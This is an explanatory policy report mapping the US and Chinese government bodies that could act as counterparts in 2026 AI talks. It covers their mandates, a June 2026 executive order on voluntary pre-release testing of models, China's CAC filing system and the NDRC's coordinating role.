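# Counterpart agencies for AI, technology and security in the United States and China

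## What is a counterpart agency, and what can a map of them show?

A counterpart agency is the body in another government that does similar work or can settle the same question. Governments look for counterparts whenever they open talks on a technical subject, because each side has to decide who will speak for it and whom that person should meet. The United States and China have had to do this twice for artificial intelligence. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start new government talks, and in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular AI Dialogue and a direct channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)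 reports that the two leaders had agreed to use that term, which Trump prefers.

Counterparts can differ in name and rank, so a matching name is only a first guess. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States in economic talks with China. The matching ministry in China, the Ministry of Finance, has little to do with AI policy, although one of its vice ministers, Liao Min, reportedly helped to arrange the 2026 AI talks. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the China specialist Matt Sheehan names as Bessent's most logical counterpart He Lifeng, a vice premier who ranks above the ministries and has regularly faced Bessent on economic issues.

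### Power, knowledge, rank and permission

A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law, an order or a leadership decision gives it. Most searches for a counterpart start with the mandate because it shows whether a body has the authority to decide the matter. But officials with that authority may know little about testing AI models. They may also rank too low to reach the leader when a question needs the leader's approval, or may not be free to meet with foreigners.

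The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content and data, shows that agencies in the two countries can work on the same subject without having the same powers. In early 2024 Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* described the CAC as China's leading AI regulator, with no clear counterpart in the United States. By then the CAC had issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and it required companies to register models and test them before release. No American agency could require the same. The United States had a new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by voluntary agreement with the companies that build them. An American team could therefore include people who knew the subject, but they would have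 no power to bind companies.

The CAC is also an uneven counterpart. It has high rank, since Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Communist Party body above it. Its technical knowledge is harder to judge, because for most of its years as an AI regulator it tested models for political content, and it began to look at cyberattacks and other dangers only about two years before the 2026 talks. As far as Sheehan knows, the CAC has little experience dealing with foreign officials on technical or regulatory questions.

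Permission to meet foreigners is the hardest of these to document. One department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs coordinates the foreign affairs work of other ministries and of local governments, and advises on how to handle serious breaches of the rules. In October 2019, however, Delaney and Churchill reported the State Department's complaint of tighter control, under which American diplomats in China needed permission to meet officials or academics. The United States responded with a milder rule that required Chinese diplomats to give notice of visits to state and local officials and to universities, but not to get permission. In at least one case, the written Chinese rule is looser than the complaint suggests. A protocol guide from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs allows embassies to contact other departments in Beijing directly when an ambassador wishes to call on them, though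 a request may not lead to a meeting. The American account is seven years old and comes from one party to the dispute, so it supports only a caution that a Chinese official with the right mandate may still need someone else's consent to use it with foreigners.

### How the two states are built

In the United States, Congress creates departments and agencies by statute, sets their powers and funds them. The president appoints their top officials and can direct them by executive order, but an order cannot supply funds or legal powers that Congress has withheld. For example, Trump's order of June 2, 2026 on advanced AI set up a classified process for judging the cyber capabilities of new models. It also encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

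Most questions about AI involve several departments. The White House therefore runs the interagency process, in which departments agree on a common position, usually through the staff of the National Security Council. An American official in a negotiation normally presents a position that half a dozen agencies have already bargained over, and has little room to change it on the spot.

Each new administration also replaces the departments' senior officials, and a post that exists by an administration's choice can disappear when its holder leaves. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a briefing from the Asia Society, a New York non-profit that studies Asia, reports that this happened to the State Department envoy who had co-led the 2024 talks. The channel for those talks lapsed in the same transition.

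China's ministries answer to the State Council, the cabinet, which is headed by the premier and in which each vice premier oversees a group of ministries. The Communist Party has its own structure alongside the State Council and holds the real political power. It exercises much of its control through commissions of senior leaders, each of which directs the ministries in one field. The Party often houses the office that does a commission's daily work inside a ministry or agency, so that one staff works under both a Party name and a state name. The CAC is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and since 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology has served as the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission.

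China has historically left most diplomacy to state bodies, so a foreign delegation may meet a ministry but not the Party commission that directs it. That may be changing, as a Party commission for foreign affairs was on the Chinese list of participants in 2024. Sheehan would welcome the participation of more Party commissions.

Chinese mandates are also harder to look up. Published law sets out most American agencies' powers, while a Chinese body may act on an unannounced decision. After the release of ChatGPT, China's leaders apparently told the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy among the ministries, but they never made the assignment public. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group on this but cannot confirm it. The NDRC has been the second signatory on AI regulations since mid-2023, which is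 one visible sign of its role.

### Tracks and standing channels

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments and can commit them. Track 1.5 mixes officials, who attend in an unofficial capacity, with experts from outside government. Track 2 has no serving officials. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) both define the terms this way.

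One example of a Track 1.5 dialogue is the China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which two American research organisations ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. It brought together think-tank experts, retired officials and serving officers. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have a long-running Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Jay Kimmel, a former U.S. diplomat who now works on AI safety, cites a count by the consultancy Concordia AI of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries.

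Unofficial talks can try out an idea before any government has to take responsibility for it, and they can continue when official contact has stopped, but they cannot bind anyone. In USIP's experience, they work best when participants bring what they heard into the formal policy process. About the most they can achieve is to become official negotiations, as happened with the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as Track 2 and ended as Track 1.

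A standing channel is a line of contact that two governments intend to use repeatedly, with named leads on each side. The best current example between Washington and Beijing concerns trade. In May 2025, the *Joint Statement Between the United States and China on Trade Negotiations* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) set up a mechanism for continuing economic talks. It named He Lifeng to lead for China, and Bessent and the trade representative Jamieson Greer to lead for the United States. Meetings could alternate between the two countries or take place in a third, and lower-ranking officials could consult as needed. China's State Council calls this channel the economic and trade consultation mechanism.

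The 2024 AI talks had nothing like this to sustain them, and the Geneva meeting did not lead to a standing channel. Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) pointed out in September 2026 that more than two years had passed since that meeting without another official conversation on AI. The contrast may explain why AI ended up with the trade negotiators in 2026. According to a Fudan University analysis from that May, a practical reason was that the trade negotiators were already in frequent and stable contact after many rounds of talks. The analysis also predicted that the choice would pull the AI talks toward trade matters such as export controls.

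Even an established channel may fail when someone needs it. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart through the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for such emergencies. The Chinese side did not connect the call. Kimmel fears that an AI hotline would fail in the same way. The incident channel of September 2026 starts with a further gap, because the White House did not define "incident" when it announced the agreement.

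### The two maps of 2026

In 2024, Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Axios that officials "learn who you need to call in an emergency" through dialogues. After the May 2026 summit, he published charts of the Chinese bodies that matter for AI, with advice on which suits each subject.

| Subject of the talks | Best Chinese counterpart, according to Sheehan |
|---|---|
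| Mandatory testing and standards for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) | The CAC and the bodies under it |
| AI policy as a whole | The NDRC, which could also lead the delegation |
| The direction of the science and its long-term effects | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Practical applications and industry standards | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
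| International and multilateral governance | Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Party's foreign affairs commission |

The simpler of the two main charts colours state bodies blue, Party bodies red and mixed ones purple. Its bottom row holds the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC, which together have issued almost all of China's AI regulations. Sheehan places the CAC and the NDRC slightly above their neighbours to show their greater influence. The bodies higher on the chart give political direction and approval but seldom work on the details of rules. A fuller chart adds the member of the Politburo (the Party's top leadership) with the most influence over each organisation, and puts departments, subordinate agencies and standards groups underneath. Its dashed lines show ties other than direct reporting, including control that exists only formally or only in practice.

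Sheehan draws on published regulations and plans, the official list of the 2024 delegation, and conversations with people in China, and usually makes clear which source supports which claim. Sheehan acknowledges never having arranged official talks, and says that outsiders can barely see the bureaucratic rivalries inside the Chinese system and that parts of the account are informed guesswork. Washington also can't simply choose China's representatives from the chart, because Beijing will choose its own delegation and have views on the American one. Sheehan did not map the American side because the roles there seemed too unsettled.

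An Asia Society briefing from June 2026 maps both governments, with one chart for each and an appendix on the most important Chinese leaders. It sorts agencies by five functions: technical evaluation of models, national-security review, the consequences for industrial policy, diplomatic coordination, and political authorisation. No single body in either country combines all five. The briefing calls the main problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know most about testing models tend to lack power, while powerful agencies lack that expertise. CAISI is the main American example. The briefing considers it indispensable to any serious talks on testing, but an awkward diplomatic counterpart because it assesses Chinese models for the U.S. government.

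Asia Society requires more of a "counterpart" than the ordinary sense of the word does. It argues that talks will last only if each side has an institution with enough authority and technical expertise to define a risk, test for it and keep to what it agrees. It calls this "counterpart capacity". On that view, every agency in one government could have an equivalent in the other, and there could still be no institution able to carry out an agreement.

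The briefing relies on public documents, and its fifteen notes cite White House papers, Chinese foreign ministry statements, think-tank studies and a good deal of newspaper reporting. Several of its most useful judgments have no note, including that the National Security Agency outweighs its rivals in Washington and that He Lifeng's personal network still has influence inside the NDRC. These judgments may well be right, but readers have no way to check them. Asia Society says less than Sheehan about its own blind spots, but it concedes that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental whatever the agencies look like, that authority in Washington was shifting at the time of writing, and that powerful parts of the Chinese security apparatus stay out of view. It also warns that formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most.

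The agreement between the two maps is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Sheehan credits another Asia Society project, *Decoding Chinese Politics*, as a source. The maps also differ in emphasis. Sheehan repeatedly worries that the Chinese officials with real power often have neither the experience nor the wish to deal with Americans, while those who are good at it lack power. Asia Society worries more about expertise. For example, Sheehan considers the NDRC a logical head of delegation because of its coordinating role and its ties to He Lifeng and other senior leaders. Asia Society also notes the agency's growing influence and links to He, but describes it as occupied with data centres and industrial policy and lacking the technical staff to judge what a frontier model might do.

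## Which U.S. bodies have authority over AI?

Congress has not given any federal agency the power to license AI models. An American company can normally release a new model without asking permission, so the executive branch relies on voluntary agreements, on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and on pressure. Many offices share this work. The Commerce Department tests models through CAISI and restricts exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The other main bodies have these powers:

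| Body | Source of its authority | What it can compel | What it can only ask or advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council (NSC) | National Security Act of 1947 | Nothing itself, though the president's decisions bind departments | A common position among departments |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | A 1976 law | Nothing | Science and technology policy |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | A 2021 law | Nothing outside government | Cyber strategy and coordination |
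| Treasury Department | Laws on sanctions and foreign investment | Freezing assets, blocking transactions | Cooperation from AI companies on software flaws |
| State Department | The president's power over foreign affairs, and statutes | Licences for arms exports | Diplomatic positions on AI |
| Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and later laws | Protection of nuclear weapons information | Tests of AI models for nuclear risks |
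| National Security Agency (NSA) | A 1952 presidential directive and later laws | Security rules for the government's classified systems | Access to unreleased models, and limits on them |

### The White House offices

The NSC gets most of its influence from running the interagency process. Its staff also usually prepares the presidential memoranda that tell departments what to do. One of these is NSPM-11, Trump's national security memorandum on AI, which replaced President Joe Biden's. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, discusses it for the Council on Foreign Relations.

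The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science. Michael Kratsios, its director as of June 2026, contributed to the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which aimed largely to remove regulatory barriers. Asia Society lists Kratsios as a possible participant in talks with China, but finds little evidence of work on governing frontier models.

According to Asia Society, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross made a "major power play" to lead on frontier models and did much to shape the executive order of June 2, 2026. Asia Society thinks his office is the wrong one to lead because it normally deals with network defence, ransomware and state-backed hacking, while frontier models also raise questions about biological weapons and whether people can keep control of the systems.

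The post of White House AI adviser, or "AI czar", existed at Trump's discretion, without a basis in statute. The investor David Sacks held it until March 2026 and kept some influence after leaving. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the June order on May 21 but called it off. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he apparently changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. If so, Sacks, by then a private citizen, had more effect on the order than several of the offices in the table.

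In October, Trump gave the coordinating role to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had taken office only on August 3, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). The new body is called the Super Intelligence Force, in line with a September 29 order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

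Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel director among the force's members. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its announced tasks, coordination and outreach, require no new legal powers.

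Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, treats Clayton as the new AI czar. Unlike his predecessor, Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, thinks the NSA's little-known work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice. Within seven months, the obvious White House contact for a foreign government changed from a technology investor to the head of American intelligence.

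### State, Energy and the NSA

The State Department negotiates for the United States but cannot tell AI companies what to do. It divides AI work among its offices. The Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability handles escalation risks and emerging technologies. In a briefing, Asia Society considers the bureau the natural choice for any arms-control part of the AI talks, but doubts that arms-control methods would suit an agreement on testing and releasing models, because of the commercial interests at stake.

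On the economic side, Under Secretary Jacob Helberg leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for American AI data centres. It had 35 member countries by July 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Asia Society names Helberg as another possible participant in the talks, but again cautions that the work has not focused on frontier models.

The Energy Department has more direct experience with the models. Since April 2024, its NNSA, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The government and Anthropic also developed classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In June 2026, Asia Society described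 the tests, which depend on Anthropic's consent, as the only ongoing classified evaluations of frontier models by any part of the government.

Asia Society suggests that this work could be one of the easier subjects for the two governments to discuss early on. Neither wants nuclear or biological weapons knowledge to reach third parties, and China's AI safety framework lists misuse in those fields. Cyber risks would be harder to discuss because the United States accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and stealing intellectual property.

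The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. It belongs to the Defense Department, and its director also commands U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. VandeHei probably goes too far in calling it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them. Asia Society finds that CAISI has the most expertise in government in testing frontier models, and the NNSA's record is also evidence against VandeHei's claim. The NSA's advantage is clearer in code-breaking and hacking, where it has long had highly classified tools and a very large workforce.

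The agency would still be an awkward counterpart. Asia Society does not think a core intelligence agency should logically join the first stages of talks with China, at least until their scope is clearer. The agency with perhaps the most influence over unreleased American models may therefore be absent from talks with Beijing about them.

### Why the Treasury leads on China

The Treasury had little part in AI policy before 2026. It leads on China mainly because the AI Dialogue grew out of trade negotiations Bessent already led. Bessent has also long been interested in AI and, as Asia Society notes, runs a department close to the president. In July, Quartz relayed a Reuters report in which five unnamed sources said Bessent would lead the American delegation.

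The Treasury's work also overlaps somewhat with AI. The Treasury is responsible for financial stability, and advanced models could help attackers break into banks and payment systems. In May, Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a goal closer to the Treasury's work against illicit finance than to the technical evaluation of AI.

These reasons help explain why the Treasury was chosen, but they are weaker evidence that it can do the job alone. Bessent's staff is small, and Asia Society expects it to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that will want to take part. One of the Reuters sources also said that China wanted technical engagement rather than political talks. To provide that, the Treasury would have to borrow people from agencies it does not control.

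### The order of June 2, 2026

Executive Order 14409 is the closest thing the federal government has to a general procedure for reviewing new models. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three departments in charge. They are the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order gave them 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

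1. The agencies develop classified tests of how capable AI models are in cyber operations.
2. They set the level at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
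4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release, whereas Mitchell describes them simply as a review before release. In the second step, the NSA director's "determination" could mean the general threshold, the status of each model, or both.

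Participation is voluntary, and nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that it also provides no criteria for choosing trusted partners. This matters commercially because the government helps decide who gets a powerful model first.

The rest of the order is mostly about defending computer systems. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with help from the NSA, CISA and the cyber director. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure could use it to cooperate on finding software flaws and distributing fixes. CISA was to issue binding directives, which apply only to civilian federal agencies. The Attorney General was to prioritize prosecuting, under existing criminal laws, people who use AI for illegal hacking.

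The order does not mention the State Department, the Energy Department or CAISI, all of which matter for talks with China. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. The order mentions the national security adviser once, as one of the officials CISA should consult about its directives. Because the tests cover cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen might never count as a covered frontier model.

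### What had happened by December

The White House met its own deadline for the AI framework, at least formally. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said on August 3 that the framework was complete, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed it the same day. White House staff went over it with selected companies on August 4.

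The public has not seen the White House framework for testing AI models. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said that only participating companies would receive the details. Even allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A Chinese negotiator would have the same questions, which an American counterpart might not be free to answer.

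Particular cases show most clearly how the government treats new models. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Asia Society describes the measure on Fable 5 as a ban on use by foreign nationals, but in practice the controls ended public access to both models. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

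Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without clear authority from Congress, and that companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal think tank and a strong critic of Trump, and Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so the two are not independent judgements. The evidence about OpenAI is solid because it comes from the company's own statement, but its motive is less certain. OpenAI may have feared export controls or wanted a good relationship with a government that buys its products.

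VandeHei reported on December 6 that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them. VandeHei compares the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of the arrangement. If the report is right, the government has much more influence than the June order suggests. In late September, the companies' executives met Trump at the White House, and Trump said that they had signed a voluntary accord, which Fortune describes as self-policing.

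### The NSA and the cryptography research

In December 2026, a dispute over cryptography gave outsiders a rare view of this influence. Cryptography is the mathematics that protects online banking, private messages and state secrets. VandeHei reports that, beginning that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break it. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

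The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) noted the next day that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. By December 8 the NSA was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Both accounts of the request appear to rest on anonymous sources, so its exact terms remain uncertain.

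The companies gave their own position in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on December 5. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models, but did not announce a pause. They also seemed to politely disagree with the reported request by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

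The government got secrecy and a say over timing without issuing an order, but it may not have got the pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had agreed to one. A licensing authority could have made the pause a condition of releasing the next model. The NSA lacked that power and had to rely on persuasion. The people it had to persuade knew this, but they also knew about the June export controls.

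The government's message was not entirely consistent either. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The statements may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. But a foreign government using the new AI incident channel would need to know which assessment to act on.

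### What only Congress and the states can do

American negotiators can promise that the executive branch will meet, share warnings and follow its own policies, but not that American companies will submit their models for testing, because only Congress can create a general duty to do so. An agency could try to base a licensing system on an older law, but the companies would have a strong case against it, because the Supreme Court expects agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

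The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with required disclosures, court review and possibly a congressional override. It cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address parts of the problem. The June order makes its tasks subject to available funding, so even the voluntary system depends on Congress, which takes no part in the talks.

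A promise by the executive may also end when the president who made it leaves office. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, and a later president could revoke the June 2026 order. A treaty would last longer, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

States can pass their own AI laws, but the White House has tried to restrain them. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. It directs White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal framework that would override conflicting state laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Until Congress passes such a law, the administration has weaker tools. According to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025), the Attorney General can sue to challenge state AI laws as unconstitutional, and the order attaches conditions to some federal funding.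 Congress considered similar funding conditions earlier that year but did not enact them. The law firm DWT (2025) called it certain that states would challenge any concrete steps under the order.

In September 2025, California enacted a law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a narrower definition of an AI incident for their new channel, that alone would not change what companies had to report in California.

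## Which Chinese bodies have authority over AI?

A Chinese company normally needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it can offer an AI chatbot to the public, but the CAC does not run all AI policy. Other bodies plan the industry, pay for research, police networks and deal with foreign governments, and senior Party leaders direct them all. The State Council issued the main development plans, including the national AI plan of 2017 and the AI Plus plan of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy.

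| Body | Source of its authority | What it can compel | What it can only coordinate or advise on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information; its second role as a Party office | Security assessment and filing of public AI services | Other ministries' supervision of those services |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Its planning mandate; reportedly also an unpublished leadership decision | Conditions on the projects it funds or approves | Other ministries' AI policies |
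| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Its research mandate; its second role as a Party office | Conditions on research money | Long-term science strategy |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Its mandate over industry and telecoms | Telecom licences; ethics reviews, jointly with other departments | Uses of AI in industry |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Its mandate over diplomacy | Nothing in the AI industry | China's positions in international talks |
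| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Police and cybersecurity laws | Network security duties; criminal investigations | AI rules that the CAC drafts |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | State security and intelligence laws | Help with its intelligence work | Weaknesses it finds in software |

### The CAC and the clearance of AI services

The CAC has legal powers under statute, and it has political weight because its staff also serve as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Zhuang Rongwen has led the CAC since 2018. He also directs the commission's office and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, and the CAC's website listed all three titles on December 1, 2026. In September, the State Council replaced Niu Yibing, one of his deputies, with Zhang Yongjun, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026).

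The CAC uses security assessments and filing to control which AI services can reach the public. Under a 2023 rule, a provider must assess its generative AI service and file its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A 2026 rule covers AI companions, meaning services that imitate a human personality. Companies that must send an assessment to their province's cyberspace office include those with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (Zhang and Cai, 2026).

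For AI, filing works much more like a licence than like ordinary filing in Chinese administrative law, which usually means informing an authority rather than asking its permission. Asia Society calls it the main clearance mechanism for generative AI, and Chinese newspapers write of models that have "passed" filing and received their certificates. A July 2026 headline from Zhang and Cai's news outlet counted Apple Intelligence among seven AI models for phones that had passed, so foreign companies need the clearance too. If a provider breaks the 2023 rule, regulators can order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, to suspend the service.

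The CAC once dealt mainly with online information and now also deals with data, algorithms, large models and AI agents, according to Zhuang (2026), *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article in the Party journal *Qiushi*. Zhuang gives a political reason for this work, citing Xi's warning that the Party cannot stay in power for long unless it masters the internet. American officials who want to discuss testing with the CAC would be talking to people who see control of AI partly as a matter of the Party's survival.

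### One rule, from draft to signatures

The 2023 rule shows how the CAC and the ministries make binding policy together. The CAC published a draft under its own name on April 11, 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, and invited public comments. The CAC's leadership approved the revised text at a meeting on May 23. Seven bodies published it on July 10 as Order No. 15, and it took effect on August 15.

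According to the preamble of the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures on generative AI services, 2023), the CAC "reviewed and passed" the measures and the other six bodies "agreed" to them. In form, then, this was a CAC rule that needed the consent of the six other bodies. Nearly seven weeks passed between the CAC's meeting and publication, which would have left time for bargaining, but the order does not record when each body agreed or whether any objected.

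The text changed considerably between the draft and the final version. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a Chinese law firm's comparison of the two, shows that the draft covered companies that developed or used generative AI products to serve the public. The final version covers only the provision of services and exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore build a powerful model and use it internally without clearing it under this rule, which matters if the two governments want to discuss dangers that arise before release.

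The final version also promises to give equal weight to development and security. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, counts three new articles that favour business and notes that the task of promoting AI went to bodies other than the CAC, such as MOST, MIIT and the NDRC. No published record shows who asked for which change. The economic ministries may have softened the CAC's draft, but companies could also comment on it, and China's leaders were by then worried about falling behind the United States.

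Seven officials signed the order, in this sequence:

1. Zhuang Rongwen for the CAC
2. Zheng Shanjie for the NDRC
3. Huai Jinpeng for the Ministry of Education
4. Wang Zhigang for MOST
5. Jin Zhuanglong for MIIT
6. Wang Xiaohong for the MPS
7. Cao Shumin for the broadcasting regulator

Zhuang signed first because the CAC had drafted the rule. The order of the others is limited evidence of their power, because it follows the State Council's standard list of its departments, in which the NDRC comes before the other five. The order doesn't reflect personal rank either, since Wang Xiaohong signed sixth although he was also a state councillor and so outranked both ordinary ministers and Zhuang.

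The NDRC did not sign the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so its signature in 2023 was a change. But in March 2025 the CAC issued its rule on labelling AI-generated content with MIIT, the MPS and the broadcasting regulator, and without the NDRC. The signatures support the view that the NDRC has gained influence over AI rules, but they do not show that every rule has to go through it.

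The CAC followed the same steps with the rule on AI companions. The CAC (2025) published the draft alone on December 27, took comments until January 25, and made itself responsible for overall coordination of the field in Article 4. The final rule of April 10, 2026 narrowed the scope from emotional interaction with users in general to "sustained" emotional interaction. Legal Daily's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026) lists five issuers, again in the standard order: the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the MPS and the market regulator.

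Issuing a rule jointly does not settle which department does what afterwards. When the companion rule took effect in July, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of a state standards institute, said that departments still had to work out more detailed supervision and coordinate better (Guo, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). Zhuang similarly says that online problems in general often involve several departments and call for joint enforcement.

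### What is known about the NDRC's role

Sheehan describes the NDRC as a "super ministry" that attracts top talent and has great power over funding. Before 2023, its main role in AI policy was building up China's data centres, at first through a project called Eastern Data, Western Compute. It has since taken on two wider roles, though the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

The NDRC's better-documented role is in AI Plus, a plan the State Council published. Sheehan reports that the NDRC leads and coordinates the plan's implementation, which gives it a reason to convene other ministries on how schools, factories and hospitals use AI. This role does not obviously extend to the dangers of frontier models.

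The leadership never announced the other role, coordinating AI policy across the ministries. Sheehan sees it as part of a change of course after ChatGPT, when the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders and they reconsidered how tough they had been on technology companies from 2020 to 2022. The evidence for this role is the signatures and what people in China have told Sheehan, who does not know how well the coordination works.

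Asia Society mentions a reported leading group on the semiconductor industry, with its office at the NDRC and a separate organisation for AI. Huang Ru, a microelectronics expert and NDRC vice chair, reportedly manages the AI part. This could be the working group Sheehan had heard about, since both accounts put an NDRC vice chair in charge. But Asia Society cites no document for the group, and one that grew out of chip policy may not have much authority over model testing.

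A coordinating role would also be limited, because Chinese bodies of equal rank cannot normally give each other binding orders, and the NDRC and the CAC both have ministerial rank. If an NDRC official made the Americans a promise about model testing, the CAC would have to agree, or a leader above both bodies would have to decide.

In 2023 China's leadership created the National Data Administration under the NDRC to get more economic use out of data, and gave it part of the CAC's authority in that field. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a compromise. Companies have reportedly resisted the new agency's early attempts to list the data they hold, according to Asia Society.

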